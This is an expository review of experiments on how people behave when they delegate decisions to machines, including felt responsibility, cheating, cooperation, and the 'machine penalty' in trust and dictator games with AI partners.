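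A 2016 experiment in Jena tested this with 399 participants, mostly students. Dictators chose between an equal split of 5 units each and an unequal one that gave them 6 units and the recipient 1. Each unit was worth 2 euros. Some dictators decided alone. Others had a human partner, and the unequal split went ahead only if both chose it. In a third group, a computer made the partner's choice, but a human in the partner's place still received the money. Participants knew that the computer chose each option as often as people in an earlier session had, so they had no reason to expect it to decide differently from a human partner.

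Before learning the outcome, dictators rated from 0 to 100 how responsible they felt and how guilty they would feel about an unequal split.

| Measure | Alone minus human partner | Computer partner minus human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for the outcome | +14.1 (7.6 to 20.5) | −2.4 (−8.9 to 4.2) |
| Responsibility for the recipient's payoff | +5.5 (−4.0 to 15.1) | −3.1 (−13.7 to 7.5) |
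| Responsibility for the partner's payoff | no partner | +18.7 (6.6 to 30.8) |
| Guilt about an unequal split | +5.0 (−6.1 to 16.1) | +0.9 (−10.4 to 12.2) |

The brackets give 95 percent confidence intervals. Kirchkamp and Strobel's abstract reports no effect on responsibility or guilt, but two of the differences are significant. Dictators felt less responsible for the outcome with a human partner than alone, and more responsible for the partner's payoff when the computer chose for the partner. The obvious explanation for the second difference is that a partner who cannot choose has no influence on his own payoff.

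Kirchkamp and Strobel don't directly report the comparison that matters most for AI, between dictators with a computer partner and dictators who decided alone. Subtracting their two estimates for the outcome suggests that dictators with a computer partner felt about 16 points less responsible. A computer thus seems to have reduced dictators' sense of responsibility about as much as a human partner did, even though it has no free will and nothing to lose. Feeling less responsible may be justified, because a dictator whose choice takes effect only if a partner agrees does have less influence on the outcome, whether the partner is a person or a computer.

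Dictators felt about equally guilty with human and computer partners, though with only about 60 active dictators in each group, the experiment could have missed a difference of 10 points in either direction. They chose selfishly most often with a human partner, less often with a computer and least often when deciding alone, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The dictators also shared the decision with a computer that copied human choices, whereas someone who delegates to a chatbot leaves the decision to a machine whose choices she may not be able to predict. Kirchkamp and Strobel deliberately left unpredictable machines to later research.

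It is also unclear how outsiders judge people who use machines. In one experiment that Chugunova and Sele review, people judged a physician's wrong decision less harshly if he had used an automated aid, and gave him less credit for a right one. This suggests that they attributed some of the responsibility to the aid. But Kirchkamp and Strobel describe an experiment by Gogoll and Uhl in which impartial observers rewarded delegation to a person more than delegation to an algorithm, whatever the outcome. Participants could delegate a decision in a trust game to either a person or an algorithm that matched earlier human decisions, and only about 27 percent chose the algorithm. Observers may accept a machine as a diagnostic tool but dislike letting it make decisions that affect other people's money.

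Delegating to a machine also affects emotions other than guilt. Chugunova and Sele describe an experiment in which principals enjoyed good results less, and were less angry about bad ones, when an algorithm had done the task instead of a person. Less anger at the delegate doesn't necessarily mean less guilt, because principals might blame themselves more if they have nobody to be angry with.

Gratch and Fast argue in *The power to harm*, a 2022 review, that AI assistants make unethical behaviour easier. Köbis and colleagues cite the review in support of the risk that people will lie and cheat more when they delegate to machines. Their experiments support that prediction for some interfaces, but more cheating does not by itself mean that people felt less responsible.

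### A small model of felt responsibility

A simple model, for illustration only, shows what the responsibility account claims. Let g be the gain from cheating and c the moral cost of an outright lie, meaning how much it bothers a person to see herself, or be seen, as dishonest. Let r be the share of the responsibility she feels, from 1 if she lies herself down to 0 if she feels that the lie has nothing to do with her. She cheats if

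g > c × r

In the ten-roll die task, reporting only sixes earns 25 cents more than honest reports do on average, so g is 25 cents. Someone who would give up as much as 60 cents to avoid an outright lie reports honestly when r is 1, because she would gain only 25 cents by lying. Through a delegate, she cheats if r falls below 25/60, or about 0.42, even though she wants the money and dislikes lying as much as before.

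We can't work out r from the share of people who cheat unless we know how moral costs vary between people. Suppose the costs in one group are spread evenly from 0 to 5 dollars. When people report for themselves, only the 5 percent with costs below 25 cents cheat, which matches what Köbis and colleagues found. For half the group to cheat, as with the example data, r has to fall to 0.1. In a second group, 5 percent have costs below 25 cents, 45 percent have costs between 25 and 50 cents, and the rest have much higher costs. Again 5 percent cheat when they report for themselves, but half cheat once r falls to 0.5. The same rise in cheating could therefore mean that felt responsibility fell by half or by 90 percent.

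The model also can't separate r from c, because only their product affects the decision. A participant who picks a set of example data may feel fully responsible for her choice but not regard it as an outright lie. In that case, plausible deniability has lowered c and left r at 1. The behavior of people who wrote dishonest rules is better evidence that r fell, since they almost certainly recognized the lie.

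Feess (2024), *Estimating peoples' dilution of responsibility through delegation*, registered an experiment that gets closer to measuring r, although with human delegates. It compares how much dictators will pay to make a selfish split more likely when they decide themselves and when they delegate to a randomly chosen agent. In terms of the model, suppose the selfish split brings a dictator an extra 100 cents and her moral cost is 60. She would pay up to 40 cents for it if she had to choose it herself. If she would pay up to 70 when an agent chooses, her moral cost has fallen to 30, so r is 0.5. This estimate is valid only if she doesn't also value being in control or being able to say she never asked for the selfish split.

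### Did people feel less responsible?

The most direct test of whether delegation weakens felt responsibility is to ask people how they feel afterward. Köbis and colleagues asked many exploratory questions about moral emotions at the end of their four main studies, but found no clear interpretation of the answers. The claim that delegating to a machine makes cheating morally easier therefore rests on people's choices, without support from a matching pattern in their reported feelings.

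An unclear pattern in guilt ratings doesn't refute the idea that delegation weakens felt responsibility, because the interface changes who cheats as well as how cheating feels. Suppose honest people feel no guilt. If 5 out of 100 people lie when reporting for themselves, and each rates their guilt at 60 out of 100, the group average is 3. If 85 out of 100 cheat when delegating with a dial, and each rates their guilt at only 20, the average rises to 17, even though each cheater feels less guilt. Comparing only the cheaters doesn't solve the problem, because the dial may draw in people with more sensitive consciences than the few who would lie anyway.

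Kirchkamp and Strobel avoided this problem by asking every dictator about the same outcome, regardless of what the dictator had chosen, but people don't always predict their guilt accurately. Researchers could also have all participants tell the same lie, some in person and some through a program, and then ask how responsible they feel. However, participants who are told to lie can blame the experimenter.

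## When acting through a machine makes people fairer

Several experiments have found that people treat others more fairly when a machine acts for them. If delegating weakens people's sense of responsibility, we would expect the opposite. Jonathan Gratch, who later co-wrote *The power to harm*, ran some of these experiments with Celso de Melo and Stacy Marsella. In the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019), he says the results surprised the team. They had expected AI representatives to make people more selfish because some earlier work suggested that human intermediaries do.

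### Programming a car and driving one

De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019), in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, ran five computerized experiments with a total of 1,225 volunteers to compare people who drive a car with people who program one. In the first, according to Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?*, 96 Americans each played a prisoner's dilemma with three others. When their simulated car stopped, they chose whether to turn on the air conditioner for their own comfort or leave it off to save energy. Half chose on the spot, and the other half programmed their autonomous vehicle in advance. Everyone played ten rounds without communicating. The programmers left the air conditioner off significantly more often than the drivers, and the difference did not depend on how selfish or generous participants said they were.

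Carne's *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* describes the other four experiments, which tested why this happens and how far it extends. De Melo and colleagues conclude from the second experiment that programming makes selfish short-term rewards less salient, so people give them less weight. Pacific Standard illustrates this with a driver at a stoplight who reflexively turns on the cold air. But the volunteers were sitting at a computer, so they were tempted by a payoff on a screen rather than by the heat.

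In the third experiment, participants could reprogram their vehicles during the game, and they still cooperated more than drivers did. In the fourth, participants adjusted their programs to how the other players had behaved, but programming increased cooperation whether the others were cooperative or competitive. The same effect appeared in the fifth, which replaced the cars with an abstract social dilemma, so the first result is unlikely to have come only from people's views about saving energy or cars.

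In all of these experiments the owner programmed the machine, but de Melo points out that governments and manufacturers will also influence how real vehicles behave. He also mentions research on cars that must sacrifice either their driver or a larger number of other people. People want other people's cars to save the most lives but their own car to protect them. Programming in advance doesn't make people put the common good first when their own lives are at stake.

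### Offers and refusals through an agent

The team had already found a similar effect in bargaining. In *Do As I Say, Not As I Do* (2016), De Melo, Marsella and Gratch had 194 Americans propose how to split 20 tickets for a $30 lottery with another player. Participants either made the offer themselves or programmed an agent to make it. Each played one round of the ultimatum game and one round of the impunity game. Responders can reject the offer in both games, but in the impunity game the proposer keeps his share and only the responder loses hers, so he has no reason to fear a rejection.

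Proposers offered an average of 7.09 tickets through an agent and 6.33 directly (p = 0.042). Offers were much higher in the ultimatum game than in the impunity game, but the researchers found no sign that the effect of using an agent differed between the two. So people probably weren't offering more through agents just because they feared rejection.

De Melo and colleagues suggest that people care about their reputation when an agent represents them, since the agent may go on to deal with many others. They did not test this explanation, and their design makes it doubtful, because the experiment was fully anonymous and the agent made one offer per game, each to a different player.

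In the same experiment, participants who believed they faced an agent acting for another participant offered less, averaging 6.29 tickets compared with 7.13 for a person. Someone who uses an agent may therefore end up with fewer tickets, both by offering more and by receiving less. If the two effects add up, they would almost cancel out when both sides use agents, and offers would be about as generous as between two people.

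In *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented*, De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018) gave responders only unfair offers. Responders rejected more of them when they had programmed an agent than when they answered directly. In a longer negotiation over several issues, the counterpart made unfair offers throughout. Participants who used an agent, which they taught by giving example responses to different offers, were less likely to reach an agreement.

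De Melo and colleagues count both generous offers and refusals as fairness, but the two have different consequences. A responder who refuses 2 dollars out of 10 loses 2 dollars and costs the proposer 8. In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, her refusal implies that α, which measures how much she minds being behind, is above one third, but it doesn't show how much she would give when ahead.

Other researchers have found that people make their agents more selfish. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) cites three studies of negotiation and trading in which people designed agents that behaved more like the self-interested players of game theory. De Melo and colleagues suggested that the tougher demands in one of these studies, by Grosz and colleagues, might reflect a concern for a fair deal.

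Tough demands alone don't show whether someone wants an equal split or as much as possible, because both kinds of people would turn down 30 percent. To tell them apart, researchers would have to see what each asks for when she could get 70 percent.

### A shared target

Fernández Domingos and colleagues studied delegation in a collective-risk dilemma, a game in which six players each start with 40 units and pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the group pays in at least 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, there is a 90 percent chance that everyone loses it.

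A player who pays 2 units every round contributes her share and ends up with 20 if the group succeeds. If nobody pays, each player has a 10 percent chance of keeping 40, worth 4 on average. The group is therefore much better off reaching the target, but each player would like the others to pay for it.

In one version, participants picked one of five agents to play all ten rounds for them. Three of the agents each paid a fixed amount every round, one paid only when the others had paid enough in the previous round, and one paid only when the others had not paid more than enough. The researchers labelled the agents with letters, not as fair or selfish. In another version, participants set their agent's rules themselves. In a third, three people played alongside three agents that participants in successful groups had programmed earlier.

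| Who played | Number of groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 12 | 66.7% |
| Six agents picked from a list | 15 | 87% |
| Six agents with rules set by participants | 8 | 87.5% |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 68.8% |

The success rates only hint that delegation helps, partly because there were few groups. In total, 20 of the 23 groups that delegated succeeded, compared with 8 of the 12 that played directly. By Fisher's exact test, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five. The team had also described the directly playing groups in an earlier paper.

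The choice of agents is a further hint that delegating can make people fairer. More participants than the researchers' model of human play predicted picked the agent that always pays 4 units, and fewer picked the one that never pays. But payoffs varied more when people delegated, so some ended up paying for others. Most participants also said they would rather play the next game themselves.

Participants in that experiment made one choice and could not change it. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, let people reprogram their agents for a second game that they had not known about during the first. Their experiment had 115 groups of four, each with a target of 80 units and a 50 percent risk of losing everything if it fell short. At that risk, a player who keeps all 40 units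 while the group misses the target ends up with 20 on average, the same as a player who pays a fair share of 20. A group could therefore reasonably take the gamble.

The researchers also varied how many amounts people could choose from. Some could pay 0, 2 or 4 units per round, and others could also pay 1 or 3. With three options, groups that delegated paid in more than groups that played directly, in both games, but were no more likely to reach the target. With five options, groups that delegated did not pay in significantly more, and about half of them reached the target, compared with 91 percent of the groups that played directly.

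Across both versions, 42 of the 71 groups that delegated succeeded in the first game, compared with 37 of the 44 that played directly. Terrucha and colleagues attribute this to imprecision. People who play directly can see after eight rounds that they are 6 units short and make up the difference, but people who have programmed an agent can't correct it when it falls short or overshoots. With three options, delegating groups paid in almost 92 units on average in the first game, about 12 more than they needed. Nobody gets the extra units, so paying more than necessary is not quite generosity.

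Reprogramming did not make people more selfish. Delegators whose group had failed in the first game raised their contributions in the second, while groups that had failed when playing directly contributed less than those that had succeeded. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that delegators may have felt less betrayed, or may have seen low contributions as mistakes. A simpler possible explanation is that delegators could look at each other's programs between the games and see that few were designed to freeload, which people who played directly couldn't check. Only seven groups failed when playing directly, so their reaction is weak evidence.

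### Why deciding in advance might help

All of these delegators decided before the game what their agent should do. In 2018, De Melo and colleagues tested whether deciding in advance could change behaviour by itself. They asked some responders in the ultimatum game, who had no agent, to say beforehand how they would answer every possible offer, a procedure economists call the strategy method. These responders rejected unfair offers more often than those who answered on the spot, just as responders who used agents did. Using a machine may therefore change behaviour mainly because people have to instruct it ahead of time.

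This explanation fits the generous proposers of 2016 less well. A proposer moves first whether or not she uses an agent, so programming one hardly changes when she decides. Either something else about having an agent made people more generous, or the result (p = 0.042) was partly due to chance.

Researchers have proposed three main reasons why deciding in advance might make people more cooperative. De Melo and colleagues concluded from the car experiments that the immediate reward tempts people less. They also argue that someone who has to write rules for every situation takes a broader view, considers the other side's position and relies on social norms. Fernández Domingos and colleagues add that a program commits people to their earlier decisions, so they can't give in to temptation partway through the game or stop paying because someone else has let them down.

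Commitment can't fully explain the effect, since people who could reprogram their cars at any time still cooperated more. It may matter more in the collective-risk game, where players have ten rounds in which to become angry with each other. Even there it can do harm, because players are also bound by a bad program. *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective risk dilemma is better than directly committing mistakes*, by the same team, presents a mathematical model in which groups do better with a somewhat flawed program than when people make errors playing each round themselves. The people in the later experiment didn't make enough such errors for this to hold.

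If short-term rewards simply lose some of their pull, people can become more cooperative without caring more about others. Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 30, 70 and 100 points. Whatever the other player does, defecting gains a player 30 points and costs the other 70. Let k be the weight she gives to each of the other's points, and s the weight she gives to each of her own at the moment she decides. She cooperates if

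70k > 30s

Suppose k is 0.3. When she plays the game herself, she gives her own points full weight, so s is 1, and she compares 21 with 30 and defects. If s falls to 0.6 when she programs an agent, she compares 21 with 18 and cooperates. Her concern for the other player is the same in both cases, but a researcher who assumed that s is always 1 would conclude that k had risen from below 0.43 to above it.

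### Why people program agents to be fair but ask them to cheat

Han and colleagues list it as an open question whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative and honest. The studies so far seem to contradict each other, but their participants did quite different tasks.

| What the principal does | Must she spell out the act? | Does she decide in advance? | Who loses if she is selfish or dishonest? | Can she deny having asked for it? |
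|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes rules for reporting die rolls | Yes | Yes | The researchers | Hardly |
| Picks example data or sets a dial | No | Yes | The researchers | Yes |
| Writes an instruction for a tax report | Up to her | Yes | A charity | Depends on the wording |
| Programs an offer or a response | Yes | Yes | The other player | Hardly |
| Programs a car | Yes | Yes | Three other players | Hardly |
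| Picks or programs an agent for the collective-risk game | Yes | Yes | The group, including her | Hardly |

All of these delegators decided in advance, so that can't explain why some were fair and others dishonest. Someone who writes a reporting rule for each of the six numbers on a die is using something very close to the strategy method, yet people cheated more this way than when they reported the rolls themselves. Thinking ahead therefore doesn't make people honest in general. It might help only when there is another person whose position they can consider, but none of these studies tested that. One simple test would be to have people write the same six rules for their own reports, without a program.

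Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned people to interfaces that differed in how precisely they had to spell out what they wanted, and found more cheating with the vaguer ones. But they tested this only for honesty. In the fairness experiments, people had to enter an offer, state a response or choose a contribution rule. No proposer could instead set a dial between "be fair" and "maximize my tickets", and the extra generosity might well disappear if they could.

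The evidence on deniability is less direct, because interfaces that let people be vague also let them deny what they asked for. An experiment could separate vagueness from deniability by having some participants use a vague interface and then sign a statement of what the program will do. The dictators in Kuang, Dana and Weber's study became less generous when the consequences were uncertain, but they had no machine to delegate to. It is a reasonable guess that the same thing happens with a vague AI interface.

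Comparing the die task with the fairness games shows little about the effect of a visible victim, because the tasks differ in so many other ways. The tax task replaced the researchers with a charity as the victim, but it also added a familiar legal duty and written instructions. A visible victim also isn't enough to keep people fair. In Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber's study, principals could get a selfish result without asking for one, and they left other participants with less.

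The studies also differ in how much fairness conflicts with self-interest. Lying about a die roll is pure gain for the principal, whereas a player who pays her share in the collective-risk game also protects her own money. Fernández Domingos and colleagues mention an experiment by Corazzini, Cotton and Reggiani in which delegating to other people also raised contributions in a similar game with a target. Delegation, whether to a person or a machine, may help groups in such games because they need to coordinate.

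The most plausible explanation is that people acting through a machine treat others well when they have to say exactly what will happen to them, and worse when they can leave it vague. This fits nearly all of these results, including those with human delegates, but not the finding that people wrote dishonest rules for the die. To test it, researchers would have to vary both the interface and the victim in the same experiment. For example, people could divide money with either a stranger or the research budget, using either explicit rules or a dial.

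## How much less people give, trust and cooperate with a machine counterpart

People generally give, cooperate and trust less when they believe the other player is a machine rather than a person, a difference researchers call the machine penalty. Its size depends heavily on what people are deciding. They trust a machine with their money about as readily as they trust a stranger, but they are much less willing to give money back to a machine that has sent them some than to a person who has done the same.

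### Giving less but trusting as much

In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses*, Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2026) pooled 146 studies comparing people's responses to human and artificial partners, such as chatbots, virtual characters or robots. They included only studies in which both partners did the task equally well, so worse performance by the machine can't explain any difference in responses.

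The studies measured everything from money to questionnaire scores. To compare them, Zhou and colleagues converted each result into Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals vary. For a study with two separate groups and N participants in total, the usual formula is

g = (average with a machine − average with a person) / standard deviation × (1 − 3 / (4N − 9))

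The last factor corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. With 40 participants, it shrinks the estimate by 2 percent. Suppose dictators give a person $3 on average, with a standard deviation of $2. A g of −0.65 then means they give a machine about $1.70. If gifts follow a bell curve, about 74 percent of dictators facing a person give more than the average dictator facing a machine.

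| What the studies measured | g | 95% interval | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour, such as sharing money | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
| Moral engagement, such as moral acts or guilt | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 |
| Trust shown in behaviour | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |
| Trust reported in questionnaires | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 | 25 |
| Strategic choices in economic games | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 | 13 |

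The same figures appear in the preprint, *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025).

The largest of these differences is based on only nine studies, and the next largest on eight. Their results agree closely, which is reassuring. But Zhou and colleagues checked for publication bias only where they had at least ten studies, and they did not search for unpublished work. If experiments that found no penalty went unpublished, these two averages are too large, and we can't tell whether that happened. The categories also include behaviour that doesn't involve money. Prosocial behaviour, for example, covers both sharing in dictator games and how far people adapt to a partner's point of view in a joint task.

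There is positive evidence that people trust machine partners as much as human ones. Zhou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results on trusting behaviour are about 13 times as likely if people trust machines and humans equally as if they don't. The ratio is about 4 for strategic choices, and for trust reported in questionnaires it is too close to 1 to favour either hypothesis.

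All of these findings concern an earlier generation of machines. Zhou and colleagues searched the literature in February 2024, and none of the generative AI studies they found met their criteria. Most of the machines followed fixed rules, used older forms of machine learning or had a hidden human operator, and most participants met them only once. The preprint presents its results as a pre-generative-AI benchmark for measuring later changes.

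### Trusting an AI and then exploiting it

The trust game shows how someone can trust a machine normally and still treat it badly. The first player decides whether to send money without knowing whether the second will return any. Even a completely selfish first player will take the risk if she thinks a fair response is likely enough, so sending money mainly tests trust. The second player chooses after the first has already trusted her, and returning money only leaves her with less, so her choice tests reciprocity.

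Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, used this difference to find out why people cooperate less with AI. People might protect themselves because they expect an AI to be selfish, or take advantage of it because they expect it to cooperate. Almost 2,000 participants on an online labour market each played one game once, for up to about 2 dollars. In the main experiments, the researchers told participants the AI was being developed to reason similarly to humans, and had it cooperate as often as people did in the same game.

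Two of their games, Chicken and the Stag Hunt, are new here. In Chicken, both players get 70 points if they both cooperate and nothing if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 100 and the cooperator 20. Each player therefore earns more by doing the opposite of what they expect the other to do. In the Stag Hunt, both players get 100 points if they both cooperate. A defector gets 50 whatever the other does, and a player who cooperates alone gets nothing.

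| Game and role | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

First players trusted the AI as often as they trusted a person. Second players, who knew the first player had trusted them, shared the money with a person in 75 percent of cases and with an AI in 34 percent. In all the games, participants expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a person, so mistrust can't account for the gap. Karpus and colleagues contrast this with how people treat members of other social groups. In the same games, people cooperate less with outsiders because they expect less cooperation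 from them.

When the counterpart was a person, 74 percent of first players trusted them, though only 56 percent predicted a fair response. Both can hold because a selfish first player needs only a 43 percent chance of a fair response to make trusting worth the risk. Someone who puts the chance at 45 percent will predict betrayal but still do well to trust.

The results for simultaneous games are weaker. The gap in cooperation is about 0.3 standard deviations in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, compared with about one for second players in the trust game, using a standard conversion from percentages. Karpus and colleagues tested only whether people cooperated less with the AI, which halves the p-value. With two-sided tests, the gaps in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken would both narrowly miss the usual 5 percent threshold.

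The Stag Hunt tests a different explanation, that people just like to beat machines. A player who defects against a cooperator finishes 50 points ahead but earns 50 points less than she would have by cooperating. Few participants did this, and the 6-percentage-point gap in cooperation rates between human and AI counterparts was not significant. When cooperating served their own interests, people cooperated with the AI about as much as with a person. Those who cooperated with an AI more often cited their own gain, while those who cooperated with a person more often cited the benefit to both.

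The second player in the trust game can excuse giving nothing back, because the first player stood to gain from trusting and so may not have been acting out of kindness. Karpus and colleagues designed a game called Reciprocity to remove this excuse. The first player can end the game or pass the move to the second, who can take a safe payoff or, with no chance of earning more, leave the final decision to the first. The first player then chooses between 2 stars for each of them and 4 for herself with none for the other, with each star worth 50 cents. After a person left them the decision, 43 percent of first players chose the equal split, compared with 22 percent after an AI did. Those who took everything from the AI also reported significantly less guilt than those who took everything from a person.

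We can express the same results with the Fehr–Schmidt formula, in which β measures how much being ahead bothers someone. In the trust game, the second player's utility is 100 − 100β if she takes all 100 points and 70 if she shares, so she shares if β is above 0.3. At the end of the Reciprocity game, she chooses between 2 stars and an option worth 4 − 4β to her, so she chooses the 2 stars if β is above 0.5.

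| Lowest β at which a player shares | Share of players above it, facing a person | Share of players above it, facing an AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (trust game) | 75% | 34% |
| 0.5 (Reciprocity game) | 43% | 22% |

Within each column, fewer people pass the higher threshold, as the formula predicts. Preferences seem to differ quite a lot between the columns, although the participants came from the same pool of online workers. Either β depends on the counterpart, or people don't fully count an AI's points as another player's payoff. In a later experiment, Karpus and colleagues told some participants that the AI earned money for an institution, but second players in the trust game still exploited it. The gap shrank in Chicken, partly because people had become more cautious and cooperative in general, which the researchers link to the pandemic.

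### Unfair offers from a computer

In the ultimatum game, a proposer who doesn't care about a machine will offer it less. Proposers in de Melo and colleagues' bargaining experiment did offer an agent fewer lottery tickets than they offered a person, though that agent was acting for another participant. But indifference can also work in the machine's favour, because a responder who doesn't care about it has less reason to punish it for a low offer. She might refuse 2 dollars out of 10 from a person because she minds getting less than the other player. If a machine's 8 dollars don't count as anybody's payoff, she isn't getting less than anyone and should take the 2 dollars.

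Sanfey and colleagues found this pattern in an early brain-imaging experiment with the game in 2003, where responders rejected unfair offers from people more often than the same offers from a computer. But in a 2013 online study by Torta and colleagues, responders rejected more offers from a computer than from a person or a humanoid robot. Indifference to the computer's payoff can't explain that result, because an indifferent responder gains nothing by giving up her own share. Karpus and colleagues, who cite both experiments, call the evidence on cooperation with machines scarce and mixed.

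The near-zero average for strategic choices in Zhou and colleagues' meta-analysis is also hard to interpret because it does not separate the two roles in the ultimatum game, making an offer and responding to one. The category covers games in which players anticipate each other's moves. If people offer machines less but also accept less from them, the two differences may partly cancel out, leaving an average close to zero even though people treat machines differently in both roles.

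### Japan and the United States

Most of these experiments took place in Western countries. Karpus and colleagues (2025) repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 participants in Japan and compared them with the 604 Americans who had played the same games in the earlier study.

| Game and role | Japan, with a person | Japan, with an AI | US, with a person | US, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
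| Trust game, first player | 68% | 79% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, second player | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

Japanese second players were much kinder to the AI than American ones, even though fewer of them expected it to trust them (70 percent, compared with 83 percent in the United States). Karpus and colleagues claim more than their data allow when they describe the exploitation of AI as absent in Japan. Japanese second players shared with the AI 10 percentage points less often than with a person. The difference was not significant, but the researchers calculated that the study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. It is safer to say that the effect is weaker in Japan, and even this is clear only for the trust game, because in the prisoner's dilemma the difference between the countries could easily be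 chance.

The Japanese participants played in the summer of 2021, during the pandemic, while the Americans apparently played before it. The timing could matter, because Americans who played Chicken during the pandemic cooperated more than those who played before it. But Americans who played the trust game during the pandemic still exploited the AI, so timing is unlikely to explain why Japanese second players behaved so differently. Other researchers have found the same exploitation in the United Kingdom, which suggests that it is not limited to Americans.

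Karpus and colleagues also asked participants how guilty they felt, on a scale from 0 to 6. Americans who had exploited an AI averaged 0.7, and those who had exploited a person averaged 1.5. In Japan, people who had exploited an AI averaged 2.5, about the same as those who had exploited a person. Guilt may discourage Japanese players from exploiting machines, but these averages can't show that directly because they leave out anyone who held back to avoid feeling guilty.

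### Agents that talk and sometimes break their word

The AI in these games could not speak. Earlier attempts to get people to cooperate with machines had mixed results. Karpus and colleagues describe research in which algorithms got people to cooperate over repeated games when people thought they were playing with a person, but cooperation collapsed once they knew it was a machine. In another study, a robot that talked openly as a robot reached more efficient cooperation than people managed among themselves, but people still cooperated with it less than with each other.

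Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested cooperation with a language model in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*. They had 1,152 students in three Chinese cities play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner in each round. Before choosing, the two players each sent two messages. Some students played with other students, and the rest played with agents that ran on GPT-4, a model from 2023. The researchers gave each agent one of three personas. Selfish agents pursued their own payoff, cooperative agents pursued the joint payoff, and fair agents weighed both payoffs but slightly favored their own. In the main setting, the students knew whether their partners were humans or machines.

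| Agent's persona | How the agent played | Gap in students' cooperation, compared with human partners |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Mostly defected | About 1 standard deviation lower |
| Cooperative | Nearly always cooperated | About 0.5 standard deviations lower |
| Fair | Mostly cooperated | About 0.1 standard deviations, not significant |

The cooperative agents were dependable, and many students took advantage of them, much as players did with the AI in the American trust game. This also suggests that the Japanese result doesn't hold across East Asia, although the two experiments differ in many ways.

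Only the fair agents received about as much cooperation as people did, though with 144 students in each group, the data can't rule out a true gap of about a third of a standard deviation. The main results were the same in a second setting, where the students knew only that their partners might be machines.

Students cooperated with fair agents about as often as with each other, but they were less honest with the agents. In their messages, they agreed to cooperate with fair agents more often than with other students, but they also broke these agreements more often. They did so even though they rated the fair agents as more trustworthy, likable and fair than the human partners.

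Wang and colleagues suggest that the fair agents did better than the cooperative ones because they seemed more human, cooperating but sometimes withdrawing. In their data, students cooperated most when agents occasionally broke promises, and less when agents always or seldom kept them. Self-interest is a poor explanation for the difference, since defecting earns more in any single round whoever the partner is, and the students knew they would not meet the same partner again.

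But this curve combines all three personas. The cooperative agents kept their promises, the selfish ones often broke them, and the fair ones fell in between, so any other difference between the fair agents and the rest could produce the same peak. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the link is only a correlation. To test whether it is causal, they could vary only how often otherwise identical agents break their promises.

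Students' beliefs about each other may also have affected how much they cooperated. Wang and colleagues paid them to guess how often other participants cooperated, and those who played with fair agents guessed highest. These guesses were more strongly linked to a student's own cooperation than any other belief or impression the researchers measured. Students who played with the cooperative agents disagreed about whether others would return the kindness or exploit it. Perhaps people haven't yet settled how they should treat a machine that is always nice. However, the students guessed after playing, so they may have assumed that others behaved as they had.

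### When nobody can single out the machine

All these games involve two players, so anyone who exploits the machine knows whom they are exploiting. In a group, whether people know this depends on what they can see. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that when members learn what the group did as a whole but not who did what, the group's behaviour predicts how much people cooperate, and whether a partner is labelled human or AI does not.

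People treated machines much better here than in the trust game, but they may still care less about machines in their group than about each other. If three people and an AI pay into a common pot and see only the total, a member who wants to exploit the AI has to hold back money from the two other people as well. She also can't reward only the humans for their generosity, because she doesn't know who gave what. The mixed groups in Fernández Domingos and colleagues' collective-risk game also reached their target about as often as groups of six people, and there, too, a player who paid less put everyone's money at risk. A tougher test would show each member's contribution, labeled as human or AI, and let the others decide whom to repay.

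## Why people give machines less

A machine has no use for money, so people who give it nothing may see no point in paying it. Whether they are right depends on what the experimenters do with the machine's earnings, and many experimenters don't tell participants.

### What happens to the machine's money

Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis reviewed the instructions of more than 160 experiments for *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* and found that the experiments differed widely in what happened to the machine's earnings and what participants knew about it. In some, a real person, called a "token player", collects whatever the machine earns. In others, participants learn that nobody gets the money, or they learn nothing about it.

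The researchers then compared these arrangements in an online experiment with 1,198 people. Participants gave machines more, and reciprocated more, when they knew that a person would receive the machine's earnings than when they knew that nobody would. In the dictator game, a token player almost doubled people's willingness to share compared with participants who had no information about the money, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans*.

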